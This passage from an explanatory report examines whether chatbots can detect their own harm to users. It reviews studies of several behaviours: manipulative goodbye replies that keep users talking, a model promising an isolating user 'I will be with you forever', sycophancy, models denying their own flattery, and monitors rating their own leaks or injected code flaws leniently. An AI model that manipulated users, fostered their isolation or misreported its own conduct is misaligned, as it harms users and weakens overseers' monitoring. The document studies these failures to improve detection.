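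| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A promise of "one more thing" before the user goes | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
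| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the promise, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five lines. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. About 75% of users had repeated that they were leaving, and many had stayed to be polite.

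Part of the effect of "one more thing" comes from ordinary manners, since most people would ask a friend what the thing was. Staying an extra minute or so isn't dependence. The guilt result comes from people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, so it doesn't contradict the Replika users who described guilt toward a companion they had kept for much longer.

The promise also caused little resentment. De Freitas and colleagues showed the same replies to another 1,137 people, who rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The needy plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to quit the app, but the promise did not. A company that relied on complaints or cancellations would probably overlook the reply that kept people longest, just as user ratings of Claude did not reveal distorted beliefs.

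Goodbyes are unusually well suited to self-detection because the user states an intention, the model's next message either respects it or doesn't, and a randomized experiment has measured the average effect of such messages. But checking goodbyes would cover only some conversations. In the three sets of chats that De Freitas and colleagues searched, users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, though the share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

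### What the model could infer and what only its provider could learn

A model can at least establish the order of events from within Nadia's conversation. If she had stopped answering Ruth before she first wrote to the chatbot, no reply could have caused the break, though later replies might have prolonged it. But the line about not owing anyone an evening came before she withdrew, so it could have contributed. The order isn't enough to show whether it did, because Clara's log has the same order.

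The model can also check its own messages for behavior that trials have tested. If it pleads with a user to stay, it can identify the plea as a kind of message that keeps people talking, even if this user would have stayed anyway. Similarly, doctors often can't prove that smoking caused one patient's illness, but they know enough about smokers in general to advise the patient to stop.

The model could not honestly say whether it had caused Nadia's withdrawal, but it could say with confidence that it had repeatedly taken her side without asking about Ruth's. That is reason enough to change its approach, because asking what Ruth meant would do little harm even if Nadia turned out to be like Clara. It could also ask Nadia why she skipped the dinner. Her answer would be useful evidence, although she could be wrong about what influenced her.

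A provider can make the comparison that the model can't by randomly assigning users to either its current model or a version that asks about the absent friend. This test need not expose anyone to a more harmful chatbot than the one they already use. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Matched test conversations with simulated users would cost less, but they couldn't measure the loss of real friendships.

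Such a test would have to run for weeks. Kirk's warm versions had their biggest advantage in the first session, so a company that compared models after one conversation would tend to choose the kind that people later liked less and missed more. The company would also have to ask participants how often they see friends, because people in the French trial enjoyed their chats while eating more dinners alone. Even then, the results would help the model talking to Nadia only if the company used them in training or put them in the model's instructions.

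## How accurately language models label these patterns in transcripts

An outside monitor has an easier job than the model in the conversation, so if even a monitor can't find a pattern in the text, the model talking to Nadia is unlikely to notice it unprompted. Anthropic and others checked their monitors against human readers mainly so they could count cases, but Nguyen and colleagues studied detection accuracy for its own sake.

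### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Nguyen and colleagues drew the two parts of the taxonomy from separate literature searches. One part lists 14 behaviors in a user's messages that may point to emotional overreliance, such as claiming that only the AI understands them. The other lists 35 relational harms, including sadness, loss of autonomy, isolation and divorce. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers study how often the behaviors and harms occur together instead of assuming that they do.

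The researchers applied the taxonomy to conversations that Character.AI and Replika users had donated to an earlier study. They removed 41 purely role-play transcripts, which left 114 transcripts from 110 adults, containing 12,726 user messages. Three to five people independently labeled each transcript, and a label stood only if a majority accepted it. A harm counted only if it was linked to the AI, so merely telling the chatbot about an unhappy event elsewhere did not qualify.

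The labelers agreed fairly well before discussing their labels. The median Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for the behaviors and 0.78 for the harms. The lowest score was 0.53, for users who keep returning to the AI despite trying to stop.

Seventy-two transcripts (63.2%) contained at least one of the 14 behaviors, but only 9.8% of users' messages did. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages with a behavior label. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

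The figure of 63.2% is much too high as an estimate of overreliance. The two most common behaviors, talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, make up 62% of the behavior labels, and both can occur when reliance is harmless. One user received the companion label for asking a chatbot for a story about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behavior establishes dependence or harm.

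A harm label doesn't mean that the chatbot did anything wrong, either. When a chatbot encouraged one user to see a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers give this as an example of negative emotions, the most common harm, but the advice was reasonable. Dependency, the next most common harm, overlaps with one of the 14 behaviors, so it isn't surprising that the two often appeared together.

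The labelers found no case of isolation in any of the 114 transcripts. This is only weak evidence that isolation is rare, because most of the histories were probably too short to show it. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, whereas Nadia took a month to stop answering Ruth.

### How well the detectors found each behavior

Nguyen and colleagues then built a detector for each of the 14 behaviors, but not for the 35 harms. They did this by prompting three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run without sending private conversations to another company. Each detector received one user message, with up to five messages before it and five after, and output yes or no. The researchers scored the detectors with F1, a single number that is high only if precision and recall are both high. To pass, a detector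 needed an F1 of at least 0.70 for recognizing the behavior, and an average of at least 0.80 between that score and its F1 for recognizing the behavior's absence.

Twelve of the 14 behaviors had at least one detector that passed. The table gives the best result from any single model.

| Behavior in the user's message | Messages | Transcripts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about private life | 608 | 35 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
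| Treats the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge feelings or important choices | 87 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Is upset when it drops its role | 42 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Takes on its mood | 32 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sees it as part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
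| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Says only the AI understands or helps | 16 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | – | 0 |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |

The models failed on the two behaviors closest to isolation and compulsion. One is expressing a reduced need for other people, which Nadia came close to doing when she wrote that she had stopped answering Ruth and that the chatbot was easier to talk to anyway. No model found any example of this behavior, whatever the prompt. There were only five examples of one behavior and one of the other, so this doesn't prove that models can't recognize them. Compulsive return is also hard to see in the 11 messages a detector received, because the evidence is usually in separate sessions.

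Some of the good results are based on equally little evidence. All 27 messages expressing fear of losing the AI came from two transcripts, so the detector may work mainly on those two people's writing styles. GLM's best result for detecting users who felt less alone was perfect, but Kimi found none of the same cases.

Each result in the table is also the best of 18 attempts on the same messages, since the researchers tried three models with three styles of prompt, with and without extended reasoning. GLM's recall for users who depend on the AI for comfort ranged from 15% to 66% across prompts. The researchers also combined the three models' labels by vote, but some of the published voting results are identical to three decimal places for different behaviors, which looks like a copying error.

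A detector chosen because it scored best on a test will usually do worse on new conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested nine models as monitors for five kinds of manipulative chatbot reply, including flattery and claims to have human memories, and kept the best one, which had a precision of 85%. When 150 people then chatted with a bot scripted to give such replies, the monitor averaged 4.4 false alarms and 1.3 misses for every 10 scripted manipulations, a precision of about 66%. The script was an imperfect record of the manipulation, because the bot didn't always follow it, but human readers found very little unscripted manipulation that could explain the false alarms.

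Another reason to expect worse results in live use is that Nguyen's detectors could use up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a monitor cannot do while a conversation is happening.

### Labels for the chatbot's side

All 14 behaviors are things the user does, so even detecting them perfectly wouldn't show what the chatbot had contributed. Anthropic's attachment scale has the same limitation. Identifying the chatbot's contribution requires labeling its replies as well.

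In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used donated conversations from the same collection, along with 386 conversations from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. They had Gemini 3 Flash sort users' messages into five categories, such as distress or the expression of a belief, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement with the user's belief. Gemini's agreement with two human readers was 0.70 and 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, a measure much like alpha, and the two readers agreed with each other at 0.66.

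The model was far less reliable at identifying replies in which the chatbot pushed back, set a limit or referred the user to someone else, and found only about a third of them. A company that relied on this monitor would think its chatbot more compliant than it was. The model was better at identifying follow-up questions, with precision and recall both at 80%. That is encouraging for a case like Nadia's, where the chatbot's main fault was never asking what Ruth might have meant.

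Chu and colleagues had labels for both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies, so they could estimate how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message and track changes over time. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set limits, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, but only 8% of that increase was pushback. This drift can't be seen in any single reply. The mix of user messages stayed about the same over the four weeks, but the researchers can't rule out that what people wrote within each category changed. They also didn't test whether the drift harmed anyone.

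Moore and colleagues, who labeled the logs of 19 people harmed by delusions, also found large differences in accuracy between labels. They checked 20 messages for each label. Their model was right 9 times out of 10 when it flagged a user for expressing isolation, 7 out of 11 when it flagged a chatbot for claiming a unique connection with the user, and 1 out of 6 when it flagged a chatbot for expressing friendship. These samples are too small for the exact rates to be reliable. But three human readers all agreed on only half of the messages for the friendship label, so part of the problem is its definition, which a better model wouldn't fix.

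Moore's label for isolation covers only explicit statements, such as a user saying they have no one to talk to, and Nadia never wrote one. *AI Watchdog* defines sycophancy as hollow flattery, and her chatbot never praised her. A monitor can apply either label accurately and still miss what happened between Nadia and Ruth.

### A detector tested on 30 invented conversations

Other researchers have tried judging the whole conversation at once. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a system for stopping parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments, in this case to a chatbot. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 reads the conversation so far and decides whether the relationship is parasocial. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the system asks it five times and counts the votes.

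The test used 30 dialogues of 20 messages each, all written by Claude. In ten, a parasocial relationship developed, in ten the chatbot was only sycophantic, and ten were neutral. The table shows how many dialogues the system would have blocked at some point, depending on how many of the five votes it required to block.

| Votes required | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues blocked | Neutral dialogues blocked |
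|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

When unanimity was required, the system made no mistakes, but 30 dialogues are too few to show that it would rarely make them in general. At the 95% confidence level, true recall could be as low as 74% given ten successes out of ten, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% given no false alarms in 20 dialogues. Among a million users, a 14% rate would mean about 140,000 people flagged by mistake.

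The dialogues were probably also easier to label than real ones, because Claude wrote them to display a particular pattern and another copy of Claude looked for it. Claude was more willing to write bad behavior for the chatbot when the chatbot was called GPT-5, which suggests a bias that matters more when a model reads its own messages. In one dialogue, the user's first message included the line "You're the only source I trust now", and the system flagged it. The chatbot hadn't written anything yet, so the flag can't have been about its conduct.

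Asking the model five times helps only with random variation. The five votes come from the same model reading the same text, so if it misunderstands the text once, it will probably do so again. In six of the ten sycophantic dialogues, at least three of the five votes were wrong at some point. The repetition also takes more computation, and the system used about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot.

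Blocking a dialogue in which the chatbot is only sycophantic counts as an error in this test, and the unanimity rule scored best because it let all ten of those dialogues pass. Nadia's chatbot's fault was sycophancy, so a system tuned this way might not block her conversation until she was clearly attached.

### When real cases are rare

In the earlier example, a company has one million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, have the condition its monitor looks for. If the monitor's recall rises from 90% to 95%, it finds 1,425 of them instead of 1,350. But if it still wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it raises the same 9,985 false alarms, and its precision barely improves, to about 12.5%.

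In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of unaffected people whom the monitor wrongly flags, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 13%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14%.

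The same monitor would appear very precise in a typical test. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on one message with the behavior for every four without it, a base rate of 20%. At that rate, 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate give a precision of 96%. The researchers fixed the ratio to compare common and rare behaviors fairly, and they warn against taking the resulting precision as an estimate for real use.

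The best detector for users who depend on the AI for comfort had a precision of 79% in the test, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the messages without the behavior. In the full collection, only 178 of 12,726 user messages had the behavior. The detector would find about 138 of these and raise about 635 false alarms across the collection, for a precision of 18%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because half of the test messages without the behavior were deliberately chosen to show some other sign of overreliance, which made them harder to label. Even if all the false alarms in the test came from those messages, precision on the full collection would be about 56%.

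Even a detector that scores 100% in testing may raise many false alarms on the full collection. The best detector for users who say that only the AI understands or helps them raised none in testing, but there were only 16 real examples of this behavior, so the five test sets together can have included at most 320 messages without it. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, which would mean about 120 false alarms in the full collection, compared with 16 real cases.

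Moore and colleagues measured a similar drop directly. Half of their validation messages were ones the model had already flagged, and the other half were chosen at random. Precision was 61% on the whole set but 39% on the random half, where real cases were much rarer. They also read all 133 messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. They recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

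For a company with a million users, such a review would mean reading the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who don't have the problem in order to find the 1,425 who do.

### Requiring more than one signal

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companion apps respond to patterns that recur or build on one another, which can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company checks each of its million users in two separate weeks and acts only if the monitor flags both. If the monitor's errors in the two weeks are independent, it would wrongly flag 1% of 1% of unaffected users both times, or about 100 people. It would still correctly flag 1,354 of the 1,500 real cases, and precision would rise from 12.5% to 93%.

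In practice, though, errors in the two checks are seldom independent. A novelist who is wrongly flagged for drafting love letters with a chatbot will probably draft more the next week, and someone who is wrongly flagged for calling every app "my friend" will probably keep doing it. If half of the users wrongly flagged in the first week were wrongly flagged again in the second, about 5,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 21%. If all of them were flagged again, precision would be slightly lower than after the first check, because the second check would remove some real cases and no false ones. Using a different model for the second check might help, but two models can misread the same conversation in the same way.

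More checks also produce more false alarms, even under a rule that requires two flags. A heavy user may have 50 conversations in a month. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations at random, about 9% of unaffected users with that many conversations will get at least two flags. Among a million such users, that would be about 89,000 people. Even if the monitor also found all 1,500 real cases, fewer than 2% of the users it flagged would have the problem. The company would have to count flags as a share of conversations, or require more flags for users who chat more. The parasocial detector has a similar problem within a single conversation, because it checks again after every message and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

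A rule that required frequent flags would also miss many real cases. In the transcripts where Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance, the median number of messages with such signs was four. Nadia expressed a preference for the chatbot over other people only once, in her last message, so a monitor that waited for her to repeat it would flag her late or not at all. If the monitor also labeled the chatbot's replies, it could count the times the chatbot took her side without asking a question, which began with the first message.

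The number of signals a system should require depends on how it will respond to them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, because a false alarm can disrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive. Mild responses can still have an effect. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, a warning that people could dismiss reduced how often they followed the bot's slanted recommendations from 72% to 54%. A version that required a written answer before continuing had no significant effect.

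## How fairly a model judges its own conduct

Suppose Nadia asks her chatbot at the end of the month whether their conversations have been good for her. The model can find its four replies about Ruth in the context window. An outside monitor would read the same words as someone else's conversation. Experiments on other tasks show that this difference alone can change a model's judgment.

### The same action in two places

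Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as better or safer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated actions, mostly code patches (proposed changes to a program) and steps taken with tools, such as forwarding an email. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. Nadia's question would put her chatbot in the previous-turn condition, while an outside monitor works in something like the baseline.

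The researchers could check the ratings of code because each patch either passed the project's tests or failed them. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition, so the share of pairs that the model ordered wrongly rose from 1% to 8% and 11%. These figures apparently come from GPT-5's patches, not from an average of all ten models.

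The bias raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in a program's comments to induce security flaws. One monitor was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it appeared to be the monitor's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own act. Shifts in the other direction, toward a higher risk rating for a model's own act, were five to ten times rarer.

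When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same layouts, as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, which suggests that the layout alone does not confuse the model. The bias was strongest when a model judged text that it had actually written. A company could therefore test its chatbot's self-review on ready-made examples, conclude that the review works, and then see it fail on the chatbot's own replies.

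Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues varied only the statement of authorship in new conversations, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Longer reasoning did not remove the bias either. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more or less room to reason before it rated the risk of its code had no consistent effect. Telling Nadia's chatbot to think harder about its replies may not make it any fairer to Ruth.

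This evidence comes mainly from coding and tool-use tasks on models from 2024 and 2025, and it doesn't cover conversations with many turns. The closest test to Nadia's case used short ethical essays, which models rated as less harmful when the layout presented the essays as their own. No one appears to have published a test in which a model judges the same comforting reply from an emotional conversation once as its own and once in a stranger's transcript. Such a test would also need a standard for which judgment is correct, and no program can check whether the line in Nadia's conversation about not owing anyone an evening was a mistake.

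### Newer models judging conversations

The nearest evidence on newer models concerns a related bias, self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favor text it produced even when nothing indicates who wrote it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each play the doctor in 200 conversations with a simulated patient. The same eight models then ranked the eight versions of each conversation from best to worst, without names. For each version, the researchers calculated

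self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it.

A positive number means that the writer placed its own conversation closer to first than the others did. The average was about 0.6 places, out of a possible seven. It was 0.57 when the judges saw only two turns and 0.61 when they saw all eight, with no clear trend. Even eight turns is far shorter than a month with Nadia. For written answers to 620 real questions from physicians, the average was 1.22 places. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so stating authorship had little effect, as in Khullar's experiments. Recognizing authorship from the text itself may still matter. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference was stronger for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its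 own.

A chatbot reviewing its month with Nadia would have no rival versions to rank, so its scores matter more than its rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own medical conversations about 0.6 points higher than the other judges did. The two Claude models scored theirs 0.1 to 0.5 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them higher than the others did. This can happen when a judge scores every conversation strictly but is less strict with its own. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' ratings, so their results show only that models favor their own conversations relative to other judges, not which judges are right.

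Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged conversations in which a service agent handled a customer's complaint. Each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family, but the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. In translation, *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found no advantage when Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its own work, and *M-GATE* (2026) found a negligible one for judges from Anthropic and OpenAI after controlling for quality. Self-preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, and nobody yet knows how large it would be for a reply that comforts someone.

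*M-GATE* also points out that comparing judges can reveal only the biases they don't share. This is a serious problem for Nadia's case because, if companies have trained all their models on people's approval, every judge may favor a reply that takes her side, and each would look impartial next to the others.

### Whether models know their own tendencies

A model that knew it tended to side with users could correct for this before reviewing any particular reply. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training, even though no training example described those tendencies. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated that study's three experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer risky bets and another to write insecure code, then asked each model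 about itself, for example asking the coding model whether its code was secure. The gambling model described itself correctly in 100% of its answers and the coding model in about 85%.

The third experiment is closer to a relationship because the model was trained to influence someone. It learned to steer a conversation so that the user would say a particular word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim. When the researchers later asked the model to identify the word, between 56% and 72% of its answers counted as self-aware, depending on the word and the training method.

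Such answers may reflect less self-knowledge than they seem to. A model trained to choose risky bets might answer "risk" to a question about its preferences because the training also made it favor that word. The ability was also narrow. Bozoukov and colleagues found a pattern in the network that produced self-aware answers about gambling, but the same pattern produced correct answers about insecure code in only about 20% of cases.

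In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's self-descriptions stay accurate when further training changes the model. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general, and then trained them on correct material. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated strongly with their measured harmfulness (rank correlation of 0.79).

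The models' self-ratings were least accurate after the corrective training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, but their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The smaller models accounted for most of this gap, since the largest had nearly recovered. If the same happens with sycophancy, a chatbot whose company has partly trained it out of flattery might report that it no longer flatters users.

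All these experiments gave a model a strong new habit by training it on a narrow set of examples. A deployed chatbot's sycophancy is more diffuse, and models seem to judge it much less accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. For the sycophancy evaluation, each model predicted how often, in each of many subjects, it would abandon a correct answer to an exam question when the user objected. Across all the evaluations, predicted and actual rates were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Models almost always denied being sycophantic, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero in every subject.

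Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was just as high (0.28) when they predicted what capable AI agents in general would do. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but mostly lack one specific to themselves. Asking models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering. For behaviors where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior.

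Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behavior. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. But Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changes the behavior, so the model partly learns to describe how it behaved before the training. They also found that what it learns doesn't carry over to other kinds of behavior.

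If Nadia asks her chatbot whether it tends to take her side, a denial is therefore very weak evidence. A count of the times it did so in their conversation would be better evidence, and any capable reader could make one. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their past behavior, an outside model with the same record predicted the models' behavior better on average than the models did themselves (0.28 against 0.19). On sycophancy alone, the two did about equally well.

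### What introspection could add

Researchers have also tested whether a model can report on its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected concepts into Claude models by adding patterns representing words such as "dust" or "poetry" to their activations, then asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The models didn't say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making them answer yes.

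Smaller models do worse on this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made them more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also object that a model may notice something unusual without knowing that the cause is internal. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even after the researchers explained the difference. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model because people outside Anthropic can't alter its activations.

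In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that a model can use traces of its earlier processing to decide whether a message is its own. Those traces may be related to the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, though neither study tested this.

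Introspection, however, is mostly irrelevant to Nadia's case. Her chatbot needs to infer something about itself by reading its own outputs, which Lindsey doesn't count as introspection. The evidence that it never asked about Ruth's side is in its messages, so a model could find that evidence without any access to its activations. It could still approve of what it found, however, and perfect access wouldn't rule that out.

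### Measurements inside the network

Instead of asking a model about its internal state, its developer can measure that state directly. The activations at one layer of a network form a list of thousands of numbers, *h*, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

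*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it.

During a later conversation, software multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adds up the products. This total, called the projection, rises as the activations move toward the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can build a "persona vector" like *v* from only a written description of the trait. Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025, and sycophancy was among the first traits they tracked with them.

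Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates its usual helpful character from the others it can play. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from editor to ghost. The axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. A high projection onto this axis means the model is acting as its usual self.

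The researchers then tracked the projection through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. It stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing tasks, but fell steadily in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

In one of the conversations, a user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen and gradually withdrew from everyone else. As the projection fell, Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen. When the user resolved never to talk to anyone else again, it answered "I will be with you forever" and promised never to ask for a change. The researchers replayed the same user messages with a method called activation capping. If the projection falls below a floor *τ*, the software adds just enough of *v* to bring it back:

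*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. With the cap, Qwen was still supportive but directed the user toward other people. In a larger test, with prompts that use a role to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

A falling projection could thus warn a company that its model is drifting before anyone knows what is happening to the user. It measures the model's side of the conversation, which many classifiers of users' messages ignore. But the warning would be rough. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection, so the measure partly reflects that the user is upset, however well the model responds. Distance from the assistant isn't harmful in itself either, since the angel and demon personas are about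 equally far from it and only the demon gives many more harmful answers.

The axis might also miss Nadia's case, because her chatbot sounded like a polite assistant throughout. On a companion app, where the company has instructed the model to be Leo, the projection might be low from the first message, and the company would learn nothing new from it. A sycophancy vector would be more relevant, as would the relationship-seeking vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a model warmer or colder. Still, these would measure how agreeable or attached the model was acting, not whether Ruth deserved the criticism or whether Nadia still saw her.

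Lu and colleagues note that none of the three models they tested was a frontier model and that simulated users may not behave like real ones. Measuring activations also requires access to the network, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures a similar drift in long coding sessions from the responses alone, which an outsider could do. With either method, the model in the conversation doesn't see the measurement unless the company passes it on, so a low projection alone doesn't show that the model has detected its own drift.

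### The case against the participant as judge

The results on bias suggest an argument that the model in a conversation is a poor judge of it:

1. Training has inclined the model to please the user.
2. The history that the model must judge consists largely of its own replies and the user's appreciation of them.
3. Models judge their own actions more leniently when those actions appear in their own turns.
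4. The model will therefore tend to find less fault with its replies than it should.

There is good evidence that models tend to please users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI systems giving relationship advice approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. Claude users also tended to give a thumbs up to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices.

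However, a tendency to please doesn't always lead a model to defend itself. If Nadia asked anxiously whether the chatbot had come between her and Ruth, the agreeable answer might be yes. A model could then apologize for harm it hadn't done, and in Clara's case the apology would be false. Its confession would be no more reliable than its denial if both depended on what the user seemed to want. To learn anything from either answer, one would have to ask the model which of its replies the answer was based on.

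The history is one-sided because Nadia never objected to a reply and Ruth never had a chance to. But an outside monitor reads the same history, so this is a reason to trust the participating model's judgment less than the monitor's only if having written the replies affects how the model judges them.

The claim about leniency is the weakest part of the argument because its direct evidence comes mainly from code and tool use. It may also hold for comforting replies, and the medical conversations make some favoritism plausible. Even then, leniency would weaken a model's judgment of its own conduct without eliminating it. An AUROC of 0.89 is far better than guessing, and Claude sometimes told anxious users that they were caught in a cycle of reassurance, although it overlooked its own part in the cycle. So the model in the conversation may well notice gross faults, such as a plea not to leave,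 but it is more likely to excuse borderline ones, which are the only kind in Nadia's conversation.

### Asking a fresh copy

An obvious remedy is to give the transcript to a new instance of the same model. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, writing that the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. This would lose little self-knowledge if Blandfort and Pawar are right that a model has hardly any. Users can do it themselves by pasting the conversation into a new chat and asking the model to assess it as if it were someone else's.

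The remedy removes only the bias that comes from the position of the text. All the judges in the medical study were fresh copies reading unnamed transcripts, and on average they still favored their own conversations. A judge from another company would avoid that favoritism, but it may also reward warmth and agreement. More explicit criteria don't fully remove the favoritism either. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same self-preference with a list of five criteria as without one (1.22 places against 1.26). Asking for facts before verdicts would probably help more. For example, "Did the chatbot ever ask what Ruth meant?" leaves a judge less room for leniency than "Was the chatbot supportive?"

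Whether this counts as self-detection depends on how the self is defined. A fresh copy of the model hasn't taken part in the conversation, so by the definition used for Nadia's case it is only an outside monitor.

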